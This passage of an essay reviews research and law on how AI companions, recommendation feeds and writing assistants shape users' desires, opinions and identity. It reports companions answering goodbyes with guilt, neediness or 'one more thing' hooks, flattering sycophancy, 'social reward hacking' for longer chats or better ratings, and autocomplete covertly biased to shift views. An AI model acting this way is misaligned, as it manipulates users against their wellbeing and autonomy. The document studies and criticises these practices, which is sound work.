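| Companion's reply to the farewell | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
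|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 42 | 0.9 |
| Complains that they are leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer before they go | 55 | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Says it wants to tell them one more thing | 98 | 3.6 |

Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment and guilt did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had answered one of the five manipulative replies. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, as though they might otherwise hurt the software's feelings.

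Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so many may not have strongly wanted to leave. Even the most effective reply kept them less than a minute and a half longer than a plain goodbye did. That is a trivial loss on one evening, but an app could repeat it every night. In a later experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges. They rated the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it didn't make them more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. Replies that were needy or pretended to use force made them more inclined to do both. A company that dropped only the replies its customers resented would therefore keep the promise of one more thing, which was the most effective.

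### A month of daily conversation

Two large trials followed people for four weeks. In the first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

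People who used the chatbot longer ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness could have caused the heavier use. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group, and so did time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

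Across the randomly assigned groups, more intimate use did not consistently go with more loneliness and dependence. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than people who chose their topics freely. People assigned a voice version were less lonely and dependent than those assigned text, although this advantage was smaller among heavy users. These comparisons adjust for time spent with the chatbot, which the assigned version itself affected, so they are weaker evidence of cause than random assignment would normally provide.

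In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised the chatbot's warmth. They found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, then added or subtracted it to make five versions of the chatbot. The warmest joked, described feelings and experiences as its own, and expressed interest in its bond with the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

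In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points higher for engagement than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Even so, people who talked to warm versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew during the month. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. People felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which also occurs in addiction. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month.

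About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Most of them would probably have shown the same pattern with a cold version, since the researchers estimate that warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people, or about four percentage points. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose something they are able to give up.

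For Frankfurt, the important question would be whether these people wished they wanted the chatbot less, but nobody asked them that. Allcott and colleagues' experiment with time limits suggests a better test. If companion users would pay for a feature that ended their conversations at a time they set in advance, that would be much stronger evidence of lost self-control.

The effects were greatest at a moderate level of warmth, and the very warmest version put people off. In warmth, the typical model released in 2025 was just over halfway between the researchers' unmodified model and that moderate level. Companies usually collect ratings after single conversations, when warmth is most appealing, so training on those ratings can favour warmth, as it does sycophancy.

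### Companionship and loneliness

AI companionship is already common. A third of the British adults in the four-week trial had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily, mostly with general assistants. In November 2026, the polling company Gallup reported a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion must have had one too.

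Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the companions could still be reducing it. Suppose that, on a ten-point loneliness scale, young people who take up a companion start at 7 and everyone else is at 5. If the companion lowers its users' scores to 6, they will still be lonelier than everyone else when surveyed. Alternatively, companions may increase loneliness by taking up time that users would have spent with friends, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both loneliness and companion use. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell from their findings which explanation is right. Following the same people from before they began using a companion would help, and randomly giving some of them access would help more.

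### What should a companion aim for?

Suppose the woman who disliked her job resigns, freelances from home, and starts talking to a companion in the evenings. At first she wants its company only until she makes friends with other freelancers. Three months later she turns down their invitations because she would rather talk to the companion. If the companion serves only her present wishes, it will keep her at home.

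Aligning an AI system means making it serve what people want. Carroll and colleagues showed that this is difficult if the system can change what people want. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that close relationships may make the problem worse. The woman's affection for her companion can change what she wants, and also how she rates it, since she may be reluctant to criticise it. "Socioaffective alignment" means judging a system by its effects within that relationship over time, as well as by how well it follows instructions.

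The main danger Kirk and colleagues describe is "social reward hacking". In AI safety research, reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases to get more reward for tidying up. A companion does this socially if it uses affection or flattery to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. Engineers try to build systems that don't resist being switched off, but Kirk and colleagues point out that people's strong feelings can prevent a shutdown even when the system doesn't resist.

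They set out three dilemmas for designers:

- **Present and future selves.** The companion could talk all evening, as she now prefers, or encourage her to accept an invitation.
- **Self and system.** If it does encourage her, it must do so without replacing her judgment with its own influence.
- **Companions and people.** Its company may comfort her, but it may also make human company seem like too much effort.

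The proposal identifies these conflicts without resolving them, so designers still have to choose which version of a user to serve. Its most useful suggestion is that systems should help users notice patterns in the relationship that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. This is close to Christman's test, and the companion could apply it by showing the woman how many invitations she had declined since they began talking. But she may trust the companion's account because she is attached to the companion. A record she could inspect herself or show to a friend would depend less on that trust.

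### Human attachments also bind

Defenders of AI companions can point out that people are supposed to find it hard to leave those they love. A parent can't walk away from a child without grief and guilt, but few people would conclude that parents don't govern themselves. If every strong attachment reduced autonomy, the most autonomous person would be someone who cared about nobody. On relational accounts of autonomy, good relationships help people become autonomous.

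Many users say chatbots have helped them in this way. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions in which people described using language models to rehearse difficult conversations, find ways of coping and reflect on moral or religious questions. It also found reports of dependency, and people who post on Reddit may not be typical users. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, one woman modelled her companion on a violent former boyfriend, gradually turned it into a source of guidance, and said it had taught her to stay calm at work. Another participant believed her agency had "only strengthened". Dismissing these accounts as the product of attachment would repeat the mistake Narayan warned against when she defended women who accept restrictive customs.

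The comparison with human relationships has limits, though. A friend can be hurt, so guilt about leaving her may be justified. A companion that says it will suffer makes the user feel guilty without good evidence that it would. A friend also gets tired, disagrees and has other plans. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults said they grew more invested in AI partners because the partners were always available, took little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening anyone. In the Chinese interviews, eight people said that relying on AI had made them less motivated to see friends and family, who can't always answer at once. They still had those relationships but had become less willing to put up with the ordinary demands of them.

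This turned out very differently for two of the Chinese participants. The woman whose companion had rejected her told it things she couldn't tell the man himself, and gradually accepted that they had no future together. Another woman's therapist first suggested that she talk to an AI system to relieve her feelings, and later advised her not to rely on it so much. By then she found it hard to accept any view that didn't take her side, including the therapist's.

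## Does AI change who people take themselves to be?

Someone who asks whether a desire is really hers needs some idea of who she is, and AI systems may now supply part of that idea. "Identity" can mean the categories that other people or software put her in, the story she tells about her life, or the values she acts from. Suppose the software behind the video feed has grouped the woman who resigned with other people who watch resignation stories. She tells her sister that she has "outgrown" her job, and she may have come to value independence above security. Any of these could change without the others. She may never learn how the software grouped her, and people often tell a new story about themselves while living much as before.

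Only a change in her values bears directly on authenticity. Her categories and her story matter indirectly, because Frankfurt's and Christman's tests both rely on reflection, and people reflect with some picture of themselves in mind. If she sees herself as someone who moves on, she will probably approve of a wish to move on, wherever she got that picture.

### Reading a feed as a mirror

In *A New Algorithmic Identity* (2011), Cheney-Lippold described how marketing and web-analytics companies infer categories of identity from people's browsing. Their software might classify a man who buys his daughters' clothes online as a young woman. An essay on The Society Pages contrasts this with everyday life, where people infer other things about a person from an identity they can see, while the software infers the identity from behaviour. In *We Are Data*, Cheney-Lippold argues that people have little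 control over these identities, which are useful mainly to someone else.

But a category can change how the man sees himself only if some sign of it reaches him and he takes it seriously. If he never finds out, he just sees some odd advertisements. *AI-Mediated Self* describes a study in which children did take such signs seriously. When AI-generated portraits got their gender or age wrong, some became distressed, and some blamed themselves.

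Adults often take a feed as a sign of who they are. *The Role of TikTok Sharing Practices* (2024) summarises Bhandari and Bimo's argument that TikTok users interact mainly with a feed and the image of themselves it produces. In *The Algorithmic Crystal* (2022), Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues interviewed 24 California students who used the app. Most thought the software had learned who they were from what they watched. "So the algorithm is just you," one said, before adding that perhaps it was only trying to be. A few disliked what they recognised in the feed, such as an interest in snack foods that they considered unhealthy.

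The interviews don't show that a feed changed anyone's identity. The students mostly compared their feeds with a self they already knew, and many tried to correct a feed that got them wrong. One was sick of the Disney posts Instagram kept showing her because she used to like Disney. A white student deliberately liked posts by Black creators to get a more varied feed. A Mexican student who had found Spanish hard to learn discovered a group of people on TikTok in the same position and enjoyed the company.

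To correct a feed, a person needs some other source of knowledge about herself. Someone who is unsure who she is may take the feed as an answer, but it is poor evidence. Suppose the woman watches one resignation story out of curiosity, gets twenty more, and concludes that she must be desperate to leave. She has treated one click as twenty pieces of evidence, much as she treated the assistant's agreement as a second opinion. The feed also doesn't show why she kept watching, which might have been out of envy or horror.

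TIME's *AI Is Already Shaping Who We Are* (2026) claims that people accept Spotify Wrapped, a yearly summary of what they listened to, more readily than their self-knowledge, but it cites no study that tested this. The summary is at least based on songs the person played, although Spotify may have recommended many of them.

### Getting there first

Psychologists use the term "narrative identity" for the evolving story that connects a person's past with the future she imagines. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) starts from a related idea, the relational self. On this view, the self is a continuing process with no fixed core of preferences. Preferences emerge from a person's dealings with other people, places and tools. Generative AI "intercepts" this process when it anticipates something she would otherwise have begun herself. The paper examines interception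 in three spheres, from the outermost inwards.

The first sphere is externalised output, meaning whatever a person makes. Schiller and colleagues see little at stake in routine work, such as a call-centre script, because it already leaves little room for the worker's self. They see more at stake in original work. A writer makes some choices deliberately and others by habit, such as which words she associates with each other, and her habits reflect her history. AI output tends towards an average that seldom reflects her history. Schiller and colleagues also doubt that people can feel they own work, or take responsibility for it, when it contains knowledge they don't have.

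The second is the contextual sphere, the circumstances someone acts in, including her calendar, her messages and the people around her. To find out when to leave for a meeting, she now checks her calendar, searches her email for the address and looks up the route. An assistant with access to all three could tell her when to go. This would spare her some distractions, but she would take less part in working out how her day fits together. A human secretary could do the same, but Schiller and colleagues reply that a secretary has their own life and point of view, while the assistant works entirely within hers.

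The innermost sphere is self-relating, or how a person understands her own desires. A system built to increase engagement could try out ways of arousing desires that she wouldn't otherwise have developed. Schiller and colleagues think AI companions are especially likely to do this. In one scenario they imagine, a system keeps serving her existing preferences, which makes her more predictable and makes it harder for her to notice that she wants something else. In the other, it exploits changes in her preferences by continually adapting to hold her interest.

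They also borrow Frankfurt's idea that people own the desires they endorse. They ask whether she can fully own the result when an assistant draws up, and perhaps carries out, a plan that accurately predicts what she would have done, and whether she will blame the machine if it goes badly.

The argument is conceptual, with no data. Its weakest claim is that better prediction will by itself make it harder for people to see their lives as open. A man who can predict what his wife will order at a restaurant doesn't stop her from ordering something else, but he does interfere if he orders for her before she has opened the menu. The effect of a prediction depends on whether people receive it before they have formed a view, and whether they then bother to form one.

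College application essays are a good test because students write them partly to work out who they are. *AI-Mediated Self* describes a study in which the essays American teenagers wrote with language models were less personally meaningful and less representative of them than the essays they wrote alone. The students still thought the AI essays were better, which made them less confident in their own abilities. Another study it describes found that young adults who had trouble getting help with this kind of writing from friends and family often turned to AI, and so risked losing conversations that might have helped them more than a better essay.

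The review gives the hypothetical example of an applicant who complains that an essay "does not sound like me". She might mean that it makes her seem too confident, that it presents her past as a career plan she doesn't recognise, or that it leaves out what she cares about. Editing the tone would fix only the first problem.

### Opinions in grey text

Lior Zalmanson, who predicted without data that AI assistants would take control from their users, also helped run experiments that provide some evidence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 American participants to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, and the others used a writing assistant. When a writer with the assistant paused for three-quarters of a second, the software requested a suggestion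 from GPT-3, an early language model, and soon displayed grey text that continued her sentence. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for some participants and that it is bad for others.

People whose assistant favoured one side were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote without an assistant. Some accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, but this doesn't explain the whole effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and even those who took four to six minutes showed about half the effect seen in those who finished in under 160 seconds. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant had praised social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few people noticed the bias. Only 10% of those whose views matched the assistant's suggestions called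 them unbalanced, as did only 30% of those whose views the suggestions contradicted.

The experiment had no group that only read the same arguments, so some people may simply have learned from them. Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers addressed this in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in education. GPT-3.5 offered some of them suggestions in favour of the tests, while others read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without help. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did.

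About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. These people may have differed from the rest, since they chose to refuse. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who refused probably began further from the AI's position, which makes it harder to attribute the shift to differences in who refused.

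In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks in advance and then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the side the suggestions favoured, while the opinions of people who wrote without suggestions didn't change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

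The failed warnings cast doubt on disclosure as a way to protect autonomy. On Susser and colleagues' account, influence that a person knows about is no longer hidden, yet here it changed opinions just as much. The result doesn't settle Christman's question, since people who learned about the bias may have kept their new opinions either because the arguments had convinced them or because they thought the warning applied to someone else. Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them.

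These are short-term changes of opinion, and views on fracking are central to few people's identity. But one explanation Williams-Ceci suggests would also apply to identity. People may work out what they believe partly by looking at what they have written. If so, an assistant that changes what people write also changes the evidence they have about themselves. Participants might also have adjusted their opinions to match their essays, or found the suggested arguments easier to remember. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

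*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how a suggestion can come to feel like the writer's own idea. The suggestion gets her attention, and she accepts it easily because she still feels in control. She then adapts it to her own tone, experience and reasoning. For example, the software might suggest that social media brings people together, and she might add that she found a lost cousin there. Her story is true, but she might not have chosen the point it now supports. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, and according to the paper, the persuasive effects may depend on the assistant having an opinion.

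### Sounding alike

Even without a political opinion, an assistant has a style that can affect how people write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports that suggestions make people's writing more alike and more Western, with less cultural nuance. Earlier studies reviewed by Jakesch and colleagues linked text suggestions to shorter, more predictable writing with more stock phrases. Speech may be changing too. TIME's essay mentions research finding that people now say "delve", "realm" and "meticulous" more often because these words are so common in AI-generated text.

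Everyone learned their words from somebody, so picking up a new one doesn't mean losing oneself. A lawyer in Mumbai may also want her emails to sound like a New York client's. Much of the loss is collective, because each essay can improve while the essays as a group become duller to read. An individual loses something when a stock phrase replaces a more exact one she would have found herself. This probably happens more often to people whose background is far from the model's average.

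Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help so that he knows "the seed" of the idea is his.

### Values off the rack

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen suspects that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but followed the step count because it was clearer than anything else they cared about.

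He calls this value capture, and it has three parts:

1. A person has rich or subtle values, or is still working them out.
2. Her surroundings present her with an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life.

Using a number as a rough guide differs from capture. Someone is still in charge if she counts steps for three months, asks whether she feels better, and gives up the device if she doesn't. Capture can also occur without changing a person's stated values. An academic may still say he cares about truth but judge every article by its citation count.

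Nguyen's best-documented example is the ranking of American law schools by *US News and World Report*. According to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, law schools pursued different missions before the rankings, and choosing a school often made students think about what they wanted from a legal career. After the rankings began, most students seemed to assume they should attend the highest-ranked school that would take them.

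Nguyen argues that the trouble lies in what large institutions need from a measure. England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller where the soil was fertile, and only local people could say how big one was. An acre is the same size whatever the soil, so a distant official can use it. Institutions have good reasons to prefer measures like the acre, but such measures suit individual lives badly. Nguyen was miserable when he tried to climb harder and harder rocks, and he began to enjoy climbing when he looked for elegant routes instead.

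People often agree to value capture, and may even buy a Fitbit to be captured, so it is hard to say that capture reduces their autonomy. In a 2021 talk, also called *Value Capture*, Nguyen said that internalising measures like Fitbit's damages autonomy. By 2024 he was undecided, because his earlier argument didn't hold up against feminist work on relational autonomy. He now argues mainly that a person's life goes better when her values are fitted to it. This would be true even if she freely chose values that fit her life badly.

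Most of his examples involve no AI. Feeds that display likes and follower counts fit his account well, since people join to make friends and end up chasing followers. A conversational assistant fits it less well because it usually gives no score and can adapt its advice to each user. It could even help the woman adjust her values, for instance by asking whether she still enjoys freelancing. But during training, a preference model rated each of its answers with a single score, so its advice may be more standardized than it sounds. Nobody has shown that such advice captures anyone's values, and Sharma and colleagues' main sample of Claude conversations contained no signs of actual harm to value judgments.

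### Worries and findings

*AI-Mediated Self* shows that researchers often worry about such harms, not that they have thoroughly documented them. Of the 102 papers it reviews, 72 raised risks to agency or autonomy and 62 raised risks to identity, authorship or self-perception. These risks came mainly from the papers' discussion sections, and the review combines experimental results with design ideas and fears about the future. Nearly 70% of the papers appeared in 2024 or 2025, and the review calls for studies that follow people for longer. It also covers only research on human-computer interaction, so it leaves out relevant work in psychology.

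Researchers have measured short-term changes in writing and opinion, and recorded how users describe their feeds and how students feel about their essays. They have much less evidence that AI permanently changes anyone's life story or values. The review arranges people's relationships with AI by closeness, from a separate tool to a complete merger, in which a user might say "I can't tell where its voice ends and mine begins." It found little research on mergers, the most alarming cases.

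### Friends, notebooks and Beth

The obvious reply is that other people and tools have always helped shape who people become. Schiller and colleagues recall Plato's story of King Thamus, who feared that writing would make people rely on reminders instead of memory. People do now depend on writing, and hardly anyone regrets it. Nguyen owes his love of jazz to a friend who explained what was thrilling about live improvisation. Ann, too, may owe her industriousness to a parent.

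Some philosophers argue that the mind extends beyond the body. On this view, a notebook that someone relies on to remember things can be part of her memory. A trusted AI assistant might then be part of its user, and its suggestions would no more interfere with her thinking than her own memories do.

This is a good answer to anyone who objects to AI merely because it is outside the head, but it doesn't show that what the assistant adds is really hers. The dean's brainwashers put Beth's new values entirely inside her head, and that was no reason to think the values belonged to her. A notebook also contains what its owner wrote, whereas a company can change an assistant overnight. Nguyen takes the extended-mind view as a reason for more concern. If a Fitbit is part of someone's mind, her mind includes a standard of success that someone else created and maintains.

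Growth and takeover can therefore both begin outside a person, and she can agree to either. Nguyen tells them apart by asking whether she goes on to adapt what she was given. His friend would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he still valued exactly the same things in jazz as she did. The test seems right for jazz, but it is too strict for autonomy in general, because a nun may accept her order's rule unchanged after years of thought. The test may also be too easy to pass, because a personalised system could give every user different values without any of them having done the adapting themselves.

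A better test is whether she can still learn from her own experience that a value doesn't suit her. Nguyen borrows an idea from the philosopher Elijah Millgram: people try out values by living with them, and treat interest or boredom as evidence of how well the values fit. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, Nguyen once became so bored with his writing that he nearly left philosophy after ten years. He stopped chasing the profession's measures of success and followed his curiosity instead. If an assistant had cheered him up every evening, he might have kept writing papers that bored him.

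The woman can similarly find out whether "outgrown" was the right word. After a few months of freelancing, she may notice that she misses having colleagues and decide that she had outgrown her manager but not office life. Or she may take each bad week to the assistant that gave her the word and let it explain how the week fits the story that she outgrew her job. Her sister, who remembers how she used to talk about the job, might notice before she does that her account of it has changed.

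## Do existing laws and design safeguards cover this kind of influence?

Rules against manipulation usually depend on identifying a technique and an injury, and the woman who resigned would struggle to point to either. Her feed and her assistant influenced her over months, mostly in ways she welcomed, and no single video or reply made much difference.

### What the EU prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act is a general ban on harmful manipulation by AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* recommends reading the ban narrowly, partly because the fines are so high. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Commission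 publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

The ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys "subliminal", "purposefully manipulative" or "deceptive" techniques.
3. The techniques aim at "materially distorting" people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
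4. The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, someone "significant harm".

According to the European Commission, a technique can be "purposefully manipulative" even if nobody intended it to manipulate. A system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn reward when it trains on human feedback, which is roughly how assistants become sycophantic. The ban can also cover influence that people notice but can't resist, so it avoids Klenk's objection to defining manipulation as hidden. However, it exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A company that tests its assistant for flattery and trains against it might therefore fall outside the ban even if some flattery remains.

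This condition is harder to apply to the woman's feed. The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which means drawing people's attention to some content to keep them from noticing other content. Her feed drew her attention away from her savings, but only as a side effect of keeping her watching. The guidelines also count personalised recommendations as persuasion if they are based on transparent algorithms and on users' preferences and controls. A feed with a published explanation and a settings page would probably qualify, even if she never opened either.

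"Materially distorting" rules out minor influence. An authority needs good reason to think the system can cause such distortion, which experiments could provide, but it doesn't have to prove what this particular woman would have done without the assistant. The drop in apologies after flattering advice was arguably more than minor, but the barely detectable effect of eight weeks of covert political persuasion probably wouldn't qualify.

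Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the group concerned, but they may look at particular individuals instead if the manipulation is highly personalised. This exception would matter for a chatbot that had learned to single out its most susceptible users.

The harm condition excludes the most cases. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and lost autonomy doesn't count by itself. Slow harm can qualify, because under the guidelines psychological harm may build up unnoticed and brief effects may matter if they happen often. The number of people affected is relevant, but the harm to each individual still has to be significant. A process harm with no serious consequences is therefore outside the ban.

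No court has ruled on cases like the woman's, but the guidelines suggest these results:

| Case | Likely result under Article 5(1)(a) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The feed shows her one resignation story after another | Outside | Ranking by what she watches probably isn't a prohibited technique |
| The assistant suggests that she has "outgrown" her job | Outside | The influence is minor |
| The assistant agrees with her for months, and she resigns and prospers | Outside | She suffers no significant harm |
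| The assistant keeps praising a bad business plan, and she loses her savings | Uncertain | The loss may be significant, but the company may have taken precautions or been unable to foresee it |
| A chatbot confirms a user's delusion and advises him to take more drugs | Probably inside, if the company neglected precautions | Serious physical or psychological harm is likely |

The ban can cover some companion apps but not others. The guidelines give the example of an app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour, which could meet the harm condition. An app that people use more because it is human-like and appealing is outside the ban if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

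Article 5(1)(b) separately protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. Loneliness doesn't qualify, because anyone can experience it, but temporary unemployment may. The woman could therefore be covered if she were out of work after resigning, but not because she was lonely as a freelancer. She would still have to show that significant harm was likely.

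Further prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026 under an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's guidelines predate them and don't cover them.

### California protects children from flattery

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The definition could well include a general assistant that someone confides in every evening.

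The law requires little for adult users. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and they must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The woman always knew her assistant was software, so disclosure would tell her nothing new, and nothing in the law prevents the assistant from agreeing with everything she says.

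According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the law would have required reasonable steps to stop companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. That requirement might have covered the companion that answers a goodbye by promising one more thing, but the enacted law doesn't include it.

A second law, signed on 10 September 2026, is much stricter but was written to protect children. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. Adam's Law replaces the first law's duties towards minors, and its main requirements begin on 1 July 2027.

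According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from doing any of the following with a user under 18:

- praising or flattering the child out of proportion to the context
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to have emotions, or to understand the child because of a special relationship

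By default, a child can use a companion for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Notifications are off. Memory of earlier conversations is also off, with some exceptions for older teenagers.

These duties suit slow, welcome influence better than Article 5 does. An operator must act against excessive flattery even if no one can trace a serious injury to it, and a child who enjoys the flattery is still protected. The woman would normally get none of these protections because she is an adult, unless the operator doesn't determine its users' ages, in which case it must extend them to everyone.

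Even for children, the law may not cover an assistant that always agrees. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla, who co-wrote the law, described an earlier version as preventing "sycophancy", but the enacted text refers to praise and flattery. An assistant can agree with a child, or mention only the facts that support the child's suspicion, without praising anyone. In the experiment with number sequences, examples chosen to confirm people's guesses hindered them about as much as praise did.

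*Situating Vulnerability* makes a related objection to rules about wording. It argues that a chatbot that answers "I understand, and I am here" can do the same harm as one that coolly lists options if both are available without limit, because the harm comes from how the relationship develops. Adam's Law partly meets this objection, since its limits on time and memory apply however the chatbot talks.

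California also passed a law on feeds, AB 1709, signed the same day. It requires social media companies to either stop offering "addictive" features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. The bill began as a complete ban on social media access for young people, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that worked to change it. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks the definition of addictive features is so broad that the law will amount to a ban anyway.

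The California State Assembly's *AB 1709* (2026) describes an April version of the bill that defined an addictive feature as one that is meant to maximise engagement and foreseeably leads to compulsive use. That definition fits the self-control problems that Allcott and colleagues measured. It fits less well if a feed gradually changes the interests of a teenager who watches for only half an hour a day.

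### China assesses the whole service

China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government agencies issued them, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that the rules limit how the models may behave and hold providers liable for breaches. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names users' emotional dependence as one of the growing risks that form the background to the rules.

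According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers must assess the safety of a service and report to the authorities before launching it, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These assessments could work better than waiting for complaints, because people who are happy with an assistant are unlikely to complain about it. Assessors could also compare large groups of users and find effects too small to see in any one person.

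Whether it finds them depends on what the assessors measure. A pre-launch test of single conversations could miss effects that build up over weeks, such as the growing sadness in the trial of warm and cold chatbots.

The rules apply to human-like interaction, so they are more likely to cover the woman's companion than her feed. China has regulated recommendation algorithms separately since March 2022. An assistant that agrees with her in an impersonal style might be a borderline case, although its agreement could mislead her just as badly.

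### Designs that leave the judgment to the user

A company could do more than these laws require. In a keynote lecture published by the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, the philosopher Philipp Koralus describes a dilemma. People who avoid AI will be less effective at achieving their goals. People who use it gain most by handing over higher-level work, such as deciding which options to consider, but this can become what he calls "autocomplete for life", where the judgment is at some point no longer theirs.

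Koralus proposes modeling AI on a good philosophical discussion, in which one person's questions can change another's view without making the new view any less her own. If the woman asked whether to resign, such an assistant might ask what she would miss about the job, or what would have to change for her to stay. Her answers could then lead her to a conclusion the assistant hadn't supplied.

Asking questions isn't enough to protect autonomy, because leading questions can manipulate people too. Koralus contrasts philosophers with sophists, who also raise questions and objections. He thinks the two differ in whether the discussion aims at the truth, and that no fixed sequence of questions can separate them. He also thinks seeking the truth requires a good deal of self-government, so he wonders whether AI systems would need some self-government of their own to protect ours.

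This makes the proposal hard to test. If a philosopher and a sophist could produce the same conversation, a user can't tell from reading it which kind of assistant she has. Researchers could learn more by repeating the conversation with different facts. An assistant that asked about savings only when the user already seemed reluctant to resign would probably not be seeking the truth. Giving assistants more independence would also add another source of influence, since an assistant with firm views might steer users towards them.

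*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) proposes more specific measures for AI that helps people make decisions in areas such as medicine and finance. It starts from the problem that AI seldom shows when it is failing. A radiologist who sees that a patient has breathed during a scan knows the image will be poor, but an AI system's wrong answer often looks like a right one, so users can't tell when to rely on the system and when to stop and think.

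They recommend giving users "defeaters", reasons to doubt a particular output, and carefully dividing each task between the person and the system. They also want "choice frictions", small obstacles that prompt people to reflect on what they value, and training that preserves people's skills. The woman's assistant could warn her that it had heard only her side of the story about her manager. It could help only with the facts and leave the decision to her, and it could ask her to write down her reasons before it drafted a resignation letter.

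Defeaters are easier to provide in medicine than in personal advice. A later test can reveal that an AI system missed a tumour, so developers can learn where it tends to fail, but there is no such test for whether "outgrown" was the right word to use in personal advice.

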